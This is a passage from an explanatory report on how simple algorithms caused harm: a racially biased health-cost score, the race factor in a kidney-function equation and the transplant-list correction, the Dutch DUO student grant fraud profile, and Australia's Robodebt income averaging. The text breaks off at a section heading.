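The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then replaced the model's target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, the manufacturer was planning to add similar improvements to a later version.

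### How little the doctors changed

The hospital based enrollment only partly on the score, so doctors could in principle have corrected it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients at random within each score level, at the real enrollment rates, would have made this 18.3%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black, a much larger share than they actually enrolled from the same list. Some of this gap was outside their control, because enrollment also depended on administrative rules, such as rules about which practice a patient attended. Even so, the score had more deployment autonomy in practice than the hospital's procedure suggests.

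The study shows that the score misdirected help on a large scale, but it measured only who was selected, so it doesn't count the resulting hospital stays or deaths among patients who were passed over. The harm also depends on how well the programs work. Health systems widely regard them as effective, and the study adopted the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

### What is public about the model

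Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators did. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they wrote to UnitedHealth Group that the algorithm was Impact Pro. They told the company to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identifies Optum, part of UnitedHealth, as the developer. (Federal nondiscrimination rules specific to clinical tools came only in 2024.)

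According to Hileman and Steele's summary of the vendor's documentation, Impact Pro groups a patient's claims into episodes of care and combines these with past use of services, prescriptions and laboratory results to create markers of future need. It then predicts future spending and the chance of a hospital stay. The vendor, then called Ingenix, wrote in response to the 2007 comparison that the model included past use "in a careful and complex way," with markers modelled within each condition.

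None of these descriptions gives the equation, the fitting method or the number of terms. Impact Pro may be a large regression or something more elaborate, so it would be wrong to count it as a simple model. It did perform its intended task well, explaining 24.4% of the variation in patients' later costs in Winkelman and Mehmud's comparison, the second-best result among the 11 models tested as sold.

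The form of the model probably made little difference to the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues' own cost model, trained on the hospital's data, selected an even smaller share of Black patients than the commercial score. The 84% improvement came only from changing the target. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, agree that cost is a poor stand-in for need and that choosing the target carefully can prevent this kind of bias. They take a very different view of the kidney equation.

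### The 2009 kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult has a GFR of around 100 milliliters per minute or more. Measuring it directly means giving the patient a tracer and tracking how fast it leaves the body, which is slow and expensive. Laboratories instead use a formula to estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

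The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, published the following formula in 2009:

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here eGFR is the estimated GFR and S is the creatinine level in milligrams per deciliter. For men, κ is 0.9 and α is −0.411, and for women they are 0.7 and −0.329. The "min" and "max" terms give low and high creatinine levels different effects on the estimate. When creatinine is above κ, the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect.

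Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, which is about four times the normal level. If he is not Black, the calculation is:

141 × (3.7/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^50 = 18.0

If he is Black, the last factor applies:

18.0 × 1.159 = 20.8

The blood test is identical, but the Black patient's kidneys appear 15.9% better. This difference decided when he could start collecting waiting time for a transplant. In the United States, waiting time is a large part of a candidate's priority for a kidney, and an adult who is not yet on dialysis begins to collect it only when his GFR is 20 or lower. A man on the list with an estimate of 18.0 would start collecting it at once, but with an estimate of about 21 he would have to wait until his kidneys got worse.

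His GFR would have to fall to 17.3 on the scale used for everyone else, because 17.3 × 1.159 is 20. If it was falling by 2 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 would take about 16 months. That delay matters a great deal because kidneys are so scarce. Coots and colleagues report that the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years in 2021. More than half of candidates could expect to die or be removed from the list before receiving one.

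The formula is simple in all four senses. It uses a blood test, an age and two yes-or-no facts, and anyone with a scientific calculator can work it out. But it had considerable deployment autonomy at the cut-off for waiting time, because the rule depended on the number itself. It also operated at a very large scale. Laboratories across the country used either this formula or an older one, the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) equation, which had a similar race factor of about 1.2.

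### The case for the race factor

The CKD-EPI researchers included race because it made the estimates more accurate in their data. Studies had found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black, according to Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund, quoted in HCPLive (2026). If two people have the same measured GFR but one has more creatinine, an uncorrected formula will underestimate that person's kidney function. Coots and colleagues stress that the race factor was meant to keep the estimates calibrated in both groups.

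Coots and colleagues also criticise the many hospitals that responded to controversy over the race factor by keeping the 2009 formula and reporting the "White/other" value for everyone. This makes Black patients look sicker than they probably are. An eGFR that is too low can lead doctors to diagnose kidney disease mistakenly, treat patients unnecessarily, withhold a useful drug or prescribe too small a dose. It may also put a healthier Black patient ahead of a sicker White patient on the transplant list. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers might choose this for the sake of parity, but think they should make the choice openly instead of hiding it in a formula.

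In 2021 the CKD-EPI group published replacement equations that don't use race. One uses creatinine, age and sex, and another adds cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared the formulas with measured GFR in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high.

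| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the race factor | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 |

These results support part of the case for the race factor. Simply deleting it roughly doubled the size of the error for Black patients, and the new creatinine formula was less accurate than the old one for everyone else. But the old formula had its own error for Black patients, and this was in the direction that delays a transplant. The new formula's error for them is about the same size in the opposite direction. (The errors are medians across all levels of kidney function, so they do not show how far off an estimate of 20 would be.)

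For the 50-year-old man, the new creatinine formula gives 19.1 whatever his race. He now qualifies for waiting time if he is Black, but if he is not, his estimate has risen by about 6%, which would be enough to delay a man who was just under the cut-off before. The formula that includes cystatin C requires a second blood test, but it reduces the conflict because its errors differ less between the groups. Coots and colleagues describe it as approximately calibrated, so their objection is mainly to dropping race without adding a better measurement.

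Another objection to the factor is that race is a crude input. The formula multiplied every Black patient's estimate by 1.159, regardless of muscle mass or ancestry. An adjustment that is right on average for a group can still be wrong for many of its members, and the formula had no correct category for patients who identify with more than one race.

How much accuracy matters also depends on the decision. Coots and colleagues show this with two models of diabetes risk, only one of which includes race. The model with race was much better calibrated, but 94% of people got the same screening recommendation from both. The other 6% were close to the threshold, where screening does about as much good as harm, so including race improved the total benefit by only 0.2%. The transplant cut-off is different because it rations something valuable. A patient with an estimate of 21 needs a transplant nearly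 as much as one with an estimate of 20, but collects no waiting time. Small errors near the cut-off are therefore harmful, whichever group they affect.

### Replacing the formula and correcting the waiting list

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the 2021 creatinine formula in the year it appeared. On July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant list, prohibited formulas that include race, and on January 5, 2023, it began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formulas had disadvantaged (SRTR, 2024).

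A hospital must document that the candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race factor and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdates the waiting time to the date of that test. According to the *Implementation notice* from UNOS, the nonprofit organisation that operates the list, hospitals had to search their lists for eligible candidates instead of waiting for patients to apply. They also had to notify every kidney candidate, of any race, before they started. UNOS gave hospitals until January 3, 2024, to confirm that they had finished.

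For some patients the change was large. Good Morning America reported on a woman named Evans, whose official wait had begun in April 2019. The correction moved her start date to 2015, which gave her eight years of waiting time. She said people with her blood type usually waited four or five years.

The latest counts cover January 2023 to June 2025. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received corrections totaling 51,061 years of waiting time. The median correction was 1.7 years, but the average was 51,061 / 21,119 = 2.4 years because some people received much larger corrections. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year.

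Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, whose study HealthDay summarises, examined 181,314 kidney transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. They used an interrupted time series, which fits the trend before a policy and checks for a jump when the policy starts. The transplant rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. For all other candidates, the change was 0.6 per 1,000 and not statistically significant.

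After the jump, the rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, the same pace as for other candidates. The decline, which ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* emphasizes in its headline, is therefore not a sign that the benefit to Black candidates was wearing off.

The study was not randomized, and something else that affected only Black candidates at the same time could explain part of the jump, such as the ban on race-based formulas that had taken effect five months earlier. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* adds that hospitals varied in how consistently they made corrections. However, transplant rates rose both for Black patients who joined the list before dialysis and for those who joined after it began.

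Moving some patients up a list moves others down. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, the gain for Black candidates would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others. The study did not detect a loss, perhaps because the supply of kidneys was growing or because the true effect was too small to find.

The correction also leaves out many of the people whom the old formulas affected. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations*, it covers Black candidates who registered before July 27, 2022. It cannot help a patient who died waiting, or one whom no doctor referred to a transplant hospital because her estimated kidney function was too high. Someone without an old blood test on file may not be able to prove eligibility. OPTN (2024) now monitors several results of the change to race-neutral formulas,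 including how many Black candidates join the waiting list before starting dialysis and how many die while on the list.

*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new formula unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in medication decisions, one of the uses where critics fear that underestimating kidney function will do harm.

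Responsibility for the delays is disputed. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* describes a proposed class action in which plaintiffs accuse UNOS of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment. UNOS responds that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate the scores. One body set the cut-off and others chose the formula, so each could see the combined effect as someone else's decision.

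### A faulty target and a visible coefficient

An inspector could have seen from the cost score's list of inputs that it did not use race, and from the vendor's documentation that it predicted future spending. But outsiders could not check whether spending tracked illness equally well in Black and white patients. That required the vendor's scores, the patients' medical records and their race in one dataset, so the fault came to light only when Obermeyer and colleagues obtained all three.

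The race factor in the kidney formula was printed in a medical journal, so finding it took no special access. Garimella recalls that laboratory reports before 2021 typically listed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) takes its title from the question that had to be answered to do the calculation. Yet the 2009 factor remained the recommended practice for 12 years, and the MDRD equation's factor was even older.

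Comparing scores with actual illness showed that the cost score was biased against Black patients. The same kind of test could not settle the argument about the kidney formula, because comparing eGFR with measured GFR showed that the race factor made the 2009 formula more accurate, even if it overcorrected. Critics also had to show how the error affected patients at a cut-off of 20, which depended on the transplant network's rules as much as on the formula.

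If oversight applied only to opaque models, it would have covered the cost score but not the kidney formula, which doctors could read in full. If it applied only to models with many parameters, it would also have exempted the kidney formula. Optum's public documentation isn't detailed enough to tell whether the cost score would have been covered under that rule.

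## The Dutch student grant fraud profile

The Dutch government used a score to find student grant fraud. Unlike the 2009 kidney formula, which contained a term for race that any doctor could read, the score included nothing about race, nationality or place of birth. Inspectors who relied on it still visited students from migrant families far more often than other students.

Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays student grants in the Netherlands, used the score nationally from 2012 to June 2023. Students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit, traces the history to 2007, when a regional fraud squad warned DUO's predecessor about such claims. At the time, the agency compared addresses in its files but did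 not visit students' homes. Trial home visits began in 2009.

### Three criteria and a lookup table

The profile used a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, print the complete scoring rules in an appendix:

risk score = education factor × (age and distance points + adjustment)

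The education factor is 1.2 for levels 1 and 2 of vocational education, 1.1 for levels 3 and 4, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points for age and distance come from a table.

| Distance from parents | Age 15–18 | 19–20 | 21–22 | 23–24 | 25–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode, different house | 120 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 80 |
| Up to 1 km | 100 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
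| 1–2 km | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| 2–5 km | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| 5–10 km | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| 10–20 km | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 20–50 km | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 50–500 km | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Students were assigned to risk categories by score: very high (80 or more), high (60 to 79), medium (40 to 59), low (20 to 39) and very low (1 to 19). The scale officially ran to 180, although no combination in the tables gives more than 144.

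Two invented students, both 18, illustrate the scoring. One is on a level 2 vocational course and lives with her aunt, 800 metres from her parents. Her score is 1.2 × 100 = 120, which is very high. The other is at university and rents a room 60 km from his parents. His score is 0.8 × 20 = 16, which is very low. Distance accounts for most of the gap. If the first student went to university instead, she would score 0.8 × 100 = 80 and stay in the top category.

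The adjustment adds as many as 30 points for older students who have stayed at the same address for years. If the first student still lives with her aunt at 26 and is on a course at the same level, she gets only 65 points for age and distance, but the adjustment brings her score back to 1.2 × (65 + 30) = 114.

The model is simple, and Algorithm Audit found no self-learning or artificial intelligence in it. DUO and its partners chose the criteria from experience, "common sense" and patterns they noticed while reading lists of students. The weights came from a 2010 study of 934 students. Nobody now knows how DUO selected those students, and the formulas are missing from the surviving spreadsheet.

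Algorithm Audit warns that this could have created a feedback loop. If investigators had picked the 934 students by hand, the groups they already suspected would have been over-represented and could have received higher weights, which would have led to more checks on the same groups. The missing records make it impossible to tell whether this happened. DUO considered revising the profile in 2015 but did not, so any such loop probably affected the profile when it was first designed.

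### From a score to a fine

After calculating the scores, DUO divided the students by region and gave each regional list to a caseworker. The caseworker removed some groups, including couples, single parents and people in student houses, and then worked down from the highest scores, choosing as many students for home visits as the region's contract with outside inspectors allowed. In 2014 DUO checked 3,179 students, or 1.3% of everyone receiving the grant.

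The profile therefore had limited deployment autonomy, and the European ban on fully automated decisions did not apply. But the caseworkers added to the bias. They were instructed to look for students registered near their parents, in crowded homes or with families who had small children. They could also move a student up the list for being young and living with relatives. The score already included extra points for youth and a short distance from the parents, so these students were in effect penalised twice.

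In the 2014 data, Algorithm Audit found that students with the same postcode as their parents had an average score 3.7 times the overall average, but were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to get a home visit (10.8% against 1.3%). Students on the lowest vocational courses had an average score 1.6 times the overall average and were 3.3 times as likely to get a visit.

Caseworkers could also see names. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was already known in 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits. DUO did not change the model in response.

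Bias could also enter during home visits, when inspectors tried to establish whether the student lived at the address. They sometimes questioned neighbours, whose answers could be vague. A few years after 2010, DUO noticed "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports and apparently did nothing about it. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* describes a 2021 complaint from a student with a Turkish background, who said inspectors had told his aunt, "We often see fraud among people with your background."

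DUO then decided the case from the inspectors' report. A student whom it judged to be living elsewhere had to repay the extra grant and pay a fine. The total could be thousands of euros, and sometimes more than €10,000 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Students could object and go to court, but they had to contest a finding that DUO had already made.

Holstege and colleagues report that more than 350,000 students were scored between 2012 and 2023. *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter from the education minister to parliament, reports that caseworkers selected nearly 25,000 students for a visit, about 12,000 received a visit but no penalty, and about 10,000 received both.

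### Measuring bias without records of ethnicity

In June 2023, journalists from the broadcaster NOS, the investigative site Investico and a student press agency published the first public evidence, a survey of lawyers who had defended students against DUO. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that 32 of the 70 lawyers the journalists approached supplied information, covering 376 court cases. The student had a migration background in 367 of these cases, or 98%. DUO lost one case in four.

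The 98% figure was alarming, but it covered only students who had gone to court and whose lawyers chose to reply. The pattern could have come from the profile, the caseworkers, the inspectors or the choice to go to court. DUO held no data on students' origins, so Algorithm Audit's February 2024 study could examine only education, age and distance. DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) reported that the consultancy PwC, working for the education ministry, had concluded on March 1 that DUO discriminated indirectly. The government apologised. Investigators still had to estimate students' backgrounds from surnames.

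Statistics Netherlands filled this gap in May 2024 by providing the number of grant recipients of each origin for every combination of the three criteria, rounded to the nearest ten to protect privacy. A student counted as having a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* used data from Statistics Netherlands to measure the bias at each step. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students with a non-European background were about twice as likely as others to get a high-risk score, and that caseworkers picked them for a visit 6.2 times as often. Ad Valvas, the magazine of VU Amsterdam, reports a 1.8-fold disparity even within the low-risk group.

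The figures are not enough to attribute the factor of two to the profile and the rest of the disparity to the caseworkers, because caseworkers started with the highest scores, where students with a migration background may have been especially common. But the disparity within the low-risk group suggests that the high-risk label explains only part of the difference.

Holstege and colleagues asked whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. They studied 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. For 2014, they left out students whose risk was unknown and used a clustering program to repeatedly split the other 214,599 by education, age and distance, to find groups with different shares of high-risk labels. They held back a fifth of the data to test whether the differences were real, and only then estimated each group's background from the national statistics.

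| Group in 2014 | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all at university | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2, mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3, more vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

In 2019, the program found two groups of students. In one, 17% were labelled high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 46% and 36%. The difference in labels is unsurprising, since the program sorted students by the same facts that determine the score. The important result is that the group with the higher share labelled high risk also had the higher share with a migration background. The background figures are estimates because the researchers were not given individual students' backgrounds.

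The profile gave more points to vocational students and students living near their parents, both of whom were more likely to have a non-European background. Students over 22 were also more likely to have such a background, but the profile gave them fewer points for age. Students aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents were especially likely to have a non-European background, and they received some of the highest scores.

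### Whether the profile was effective

Under European law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is adequately justified. Holstege and colleagues cite a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women. A government can justify such a rule by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Preventing grant fraud is a legitimate aim, and the highest Dutch court for social security cases has allowed risk profiling for similar purposes under certain conditions. Whether DUO's profile can be justified therefore depends largely on how well it worked.

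The profile appears to have worked very well. In DUO's *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), the agency's director-general repeats Algorithm Audit's early finding that the profile was simple and effective. DUO's checks found misuse in 38.9% of selected cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. For comparison, DUO also checked random samples of grant recipients with help from government auditors, and found misuse among 3.6% of students in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. At those rates, random checks need about 27 visits to find one case, while DUO's process needed fewer than three.

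But this compares random selection with the whole process, including the caseworkers' choices. The random samples can also be used to test the score alone, by comparing students with high or very high scores with everyone else.

| Random sample | Misuse among high-risk students | Misuse among all others |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, all types of education | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 7 of 338 (2.1%) |
| 2017, vocational students only | 2 of 111 (1.8%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |

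In 2014 the score had predictive value, though half of the misuse was outside the high-risk group. In the table's 2017 figures, high-risk students misused the grant less often than others, though chance could explain the difference. The 2017 result matters more for the later years because the government abolished the grant for new students in higher education in 2015, and by 2019 DUO was visiting almost only vocational students. It was then using the profile on students for whom its own sample provided no evidence that the score worked.

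In the 2017 sample, only two of the 59 students in the top category misused the grant. Allowing for chance, the true rate was probably below about 12%, well below the 35.3% that DUO recorded among the students it selected in 2019. The score category alone can't explain the higher rate. Caseworkers may have been good at spotting implausible living arrangements, or inspectors may have been more inclined to find misuse when they visited someone already under suspicion. The published data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

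For the individual criteria, Algorithm Audit found too little evidence that education or age predicted misuse. In the 2014 sample, none of the 24 students under 19 had misused the grant, although the profile gave the most points to that age group. Distance did predict misuse in 2014, but not among vocational students. The two samples contained only 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so a larger sample might change these results. DUO never collected one, so it could not show that its use of education and age was appropriate.

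### Why the pattern went unnoticed

DUO's use of the criteria had been public since 2012, through court judgments and letters to parliament, yet Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about possible bias. However, two lawyers told the newspaper Trouw that they had raised their suspicions in 2020 and 2021. DUO maintained in June 2023 that it had never received such signals.

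After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, DUO checked the profile for direct discrimination only. It found that the profile used no protected characteristics. In early 2023 parliament asked government bodies to remove nationality and similar data from their risk models. DUO left this profile out of the exercise because it contained no data about origin.

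DUO produced yearly reports on effectiveness, and the random samples were meant to estimate how much money it was still losing to misuse. But it had no internal standard for bias and no data on students' backgrounds that it could have used to apply one. About a year before the scandal, one of its departments proposed that an outside party investigate whether DUO had a blind spot about culture and nationality, but DUO had not yet acted on the proposal when the journalists published.

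Students could not see the pattern either, because each knew only about their own case and a visit seemed to result from individual suspicion.

### Refunds, compensation and a new system of checks

DUO stopped using the profile on June 21, 2023, and later switched to random checks that exclude vulnerable students, such as those in care homes or crisis shelters. In November 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that DUO gave some students higher risk scores without proper justification and failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). DataGuidance reports that the authority counted about 21,500 students whom DUO selected and checked between 2013 and 2022. The authority's chair has said that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in Dutch government agencies, though this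 is an impression rather than a count.

That same month, after a court ruling in October, the cabinet decided to reverse every penalty that DUO had imposed through risk-based checks since 2012. It did so because DUO had relied on unlawfully obtained information. Holstege and colleagues put the cost at €61 million. DUO began the refunds in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028.

In a letter of April 2026, the minister accepted that the state is liable for the harm. He acknowledged breaches of the ban on discrimination and of data protection law, and said the home visits violated students' privacy. Students who had a visit but no penalty will be offered €500. Those who were penalised can choose between €2,000 plus interest and an individual assessment of their losses. The government expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. DUO will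 run the scheme itself, although some former students doubt that it can judge their claims objectively.

Some of the money will go to people who did misuse the grant. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap accepts this because it treats all the evidence behind the penalties as unlawful. In a parliamentary motion two weeks after the letter, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, Boomsma (2026) objected to parts of the €2,000 payments but agreed that students wrongly labelled as fraudsters deserve compensation.

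The government has not decided what should replace the profile, though the ministry and DUO are designing a new process. Random checks treat students more equally but find far less misuse per visit. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) examines plans to bring back risk profiling and calls for strict regulation of such systems. *Principes voor profilering* (2026) proposes principles for government profiling and names DUO's checks as an example of the risks. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism recommended that the government stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether. The commission thinks that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily lead to prohibited distinctions, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

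Algorithm Audit would allow DUO to resume profiling under certain conditions. It recommends that DUO first draw a larger random sample to test each criterion, and never use the same criterion in both the score and the caseworkers' instructions. It also suggests hiding students' names from the people who choose whom to visit.

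## Income averaging in Australian welfare debts (Robodebt)

DUO's score only selected students for inspection, and an inspector had to visit before the agency demanded any money. In Australia, the department that paid welfare benefits used a calculation to establish the debt itself. The calculation was an average, with no weights and nothing fitted to past cases, which is about as simple as a model can be.

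From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, tried to recover overpayments from as far back as 2010 under a scheme the press called Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that income averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with social security law.

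### Dividing a year's income by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Tax office records usually show only the total that an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole tax year. The Department of Human Services (DHS) divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, and high enough to reduce the benefit, DHS treated part of that fortnight's benefit as an overpayment.

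Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 in that fortnight. A student with no job claims it from July to December and receives 13 × $500 = $6,500. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, so by the end of June she has earned 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

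Averaging gives her an income of $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. With that income, her benefit would have been:

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. DHS could add a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the false debt to $6,435, nearly everything she received.

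Averaging is certain to give the right answer only if the person earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period and the employer reported the right dates. When earnings are uneven, the total can still be right. A person who claims all year and earns $400 and $800 in alternate fortnights is entitled to $350 and then $150, and the average income of $600 gives $250 twice. But the errors cancel only if the department offsets them against each other and income stays in the range where the benefit falls at a steady rate. Averaging can also favour the recipient. Someone who alternates between $0 and $200 should lose $50 of benefit every second fortnight, but an average income of $100 would not reduce the benefit at all.

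Many people on benefits do not have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation that students are especially unlikely to have them, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He told the ANU Reporter that he thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he first warned about the method in 2017.

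*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn 2017), the report of an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes several people who received such debts. One woman had left her job in November 2010, but the tax records showed her working there for the full year. DHS spread her pay across the year and demanded $5,874.53. Another case involved a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his annual income online because the total was correct, and got a debt of $3,777.43. Both debts were eventually reduced to zero. In five of the report's cases, reassessment reduced the total owed from $16,211 to $1,210. These cases may not be typical, because people with badly wrong debts were probably the most likely to complain.

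### The same formula with and without staff checks

DHS had used averaging since the early 1980s. Before Robodebt, its computers compared tax and benefit records and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. A compliance officer checked the file, asked the recipient for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The guidelines allowed officers to average annual income only if "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted", and warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked for only part of the year.

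The department changed this process in two steps, which Glenn sets out in detail.

| | Before July 2015 | July 2015 to mid-2016 | From September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | 100,000 cases | 783,000 cases planned for 2016–17 |
| Who had to find the pay records | Staff, with legal powers over employers | The recipient | The recipient |
| When DHS averaged | As a last resort | After no reply or an incomplete one | After no reply, an incomplete one, or confirmation of the annual total |
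| Who did the calculation | Staff | Staff | A computer |

From July 2015, staff still calculated each debt, but they no longer asked employers for payroll records. If a person had not replied, an officer who averaged their income could produce the same false debt that the computer produced a year later. The old process had protected people mainly because staff had to find out what a person had actually earned, and much less because a human did the arithmetic.

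Staff still provided some protection during that year, because recipients who responded spoke to an officer who could hear their explanation and enter the right figures. When the online system opened fully in September 2016, DHS directed people to a website instead. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some had moved house, never received the letter, and first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

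The system became more automated as it expanded. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, members of the Ombudsman's staff, observe in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that 20,000 reviews a year became about 20,000 letters a week. They conclude that the method of calculating debts had not changed, but the quality of the information that went into it had. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

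DHS had good reason to expect this. In its 2015 pilot, only 40% of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office figures. If the other 60% also had their incomes averaged, averaging, previously a last resort, would be used in about 80% of cases.

This history is close to a test of the effects of autonomy and scale, because the formula stayed the same, but other things changed too. The earlier reviews covered only the highest-risk discrepancies, and the new online system had other faults. For example, DHS could count the same wages twice if a person had reported working for "Maccas" and the tax office had the company's proper name. No one measured the share of false debts before and after the change, and DHS told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

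About 20% of people who received a letter turned out to have no debt, roughly the same share as under the old process, and this reassured Glenn. But false debts don't show up in this figure, because a person who never replied and was given a debt calculated by averaging is counted as having a debt. The share with no debt arguably should have risen once the department moved on to lower-risk cases. It may have stayed the same because averaging was creating debts where payslips would have shown none.

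The department did make one relevant estimate before the scheme began. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a planning document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. This is a net figure for a very large group, so debts that were far too high and debts that were too low would partly cancel out. It therefore doesn't show how large the error could be for one person, such as someone billed $5,850.

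Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure. From 2013 to 2015 it used a system called MiDAS to compare benefit claims with employers' records and accuse people of fraud, often with no human review. In some cases MiDAS spread a worker's pay evenly over a three-month quarter, so that people seemed to have earned money in weeks when they had correctly claimed benefits. It also sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and a failure to reply could lead to a finding of fraud. The agency later had staff re-examine past cases, and they found no fraud in 93% of the first 22,427 automated findings they reviewed. The full review put the error rate at 85% for 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and 44% for 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the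 staff contributed, and staff involvement still left a terrible error rate. (Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have received too much by mistake.)

### The government's justification and why it failed in law

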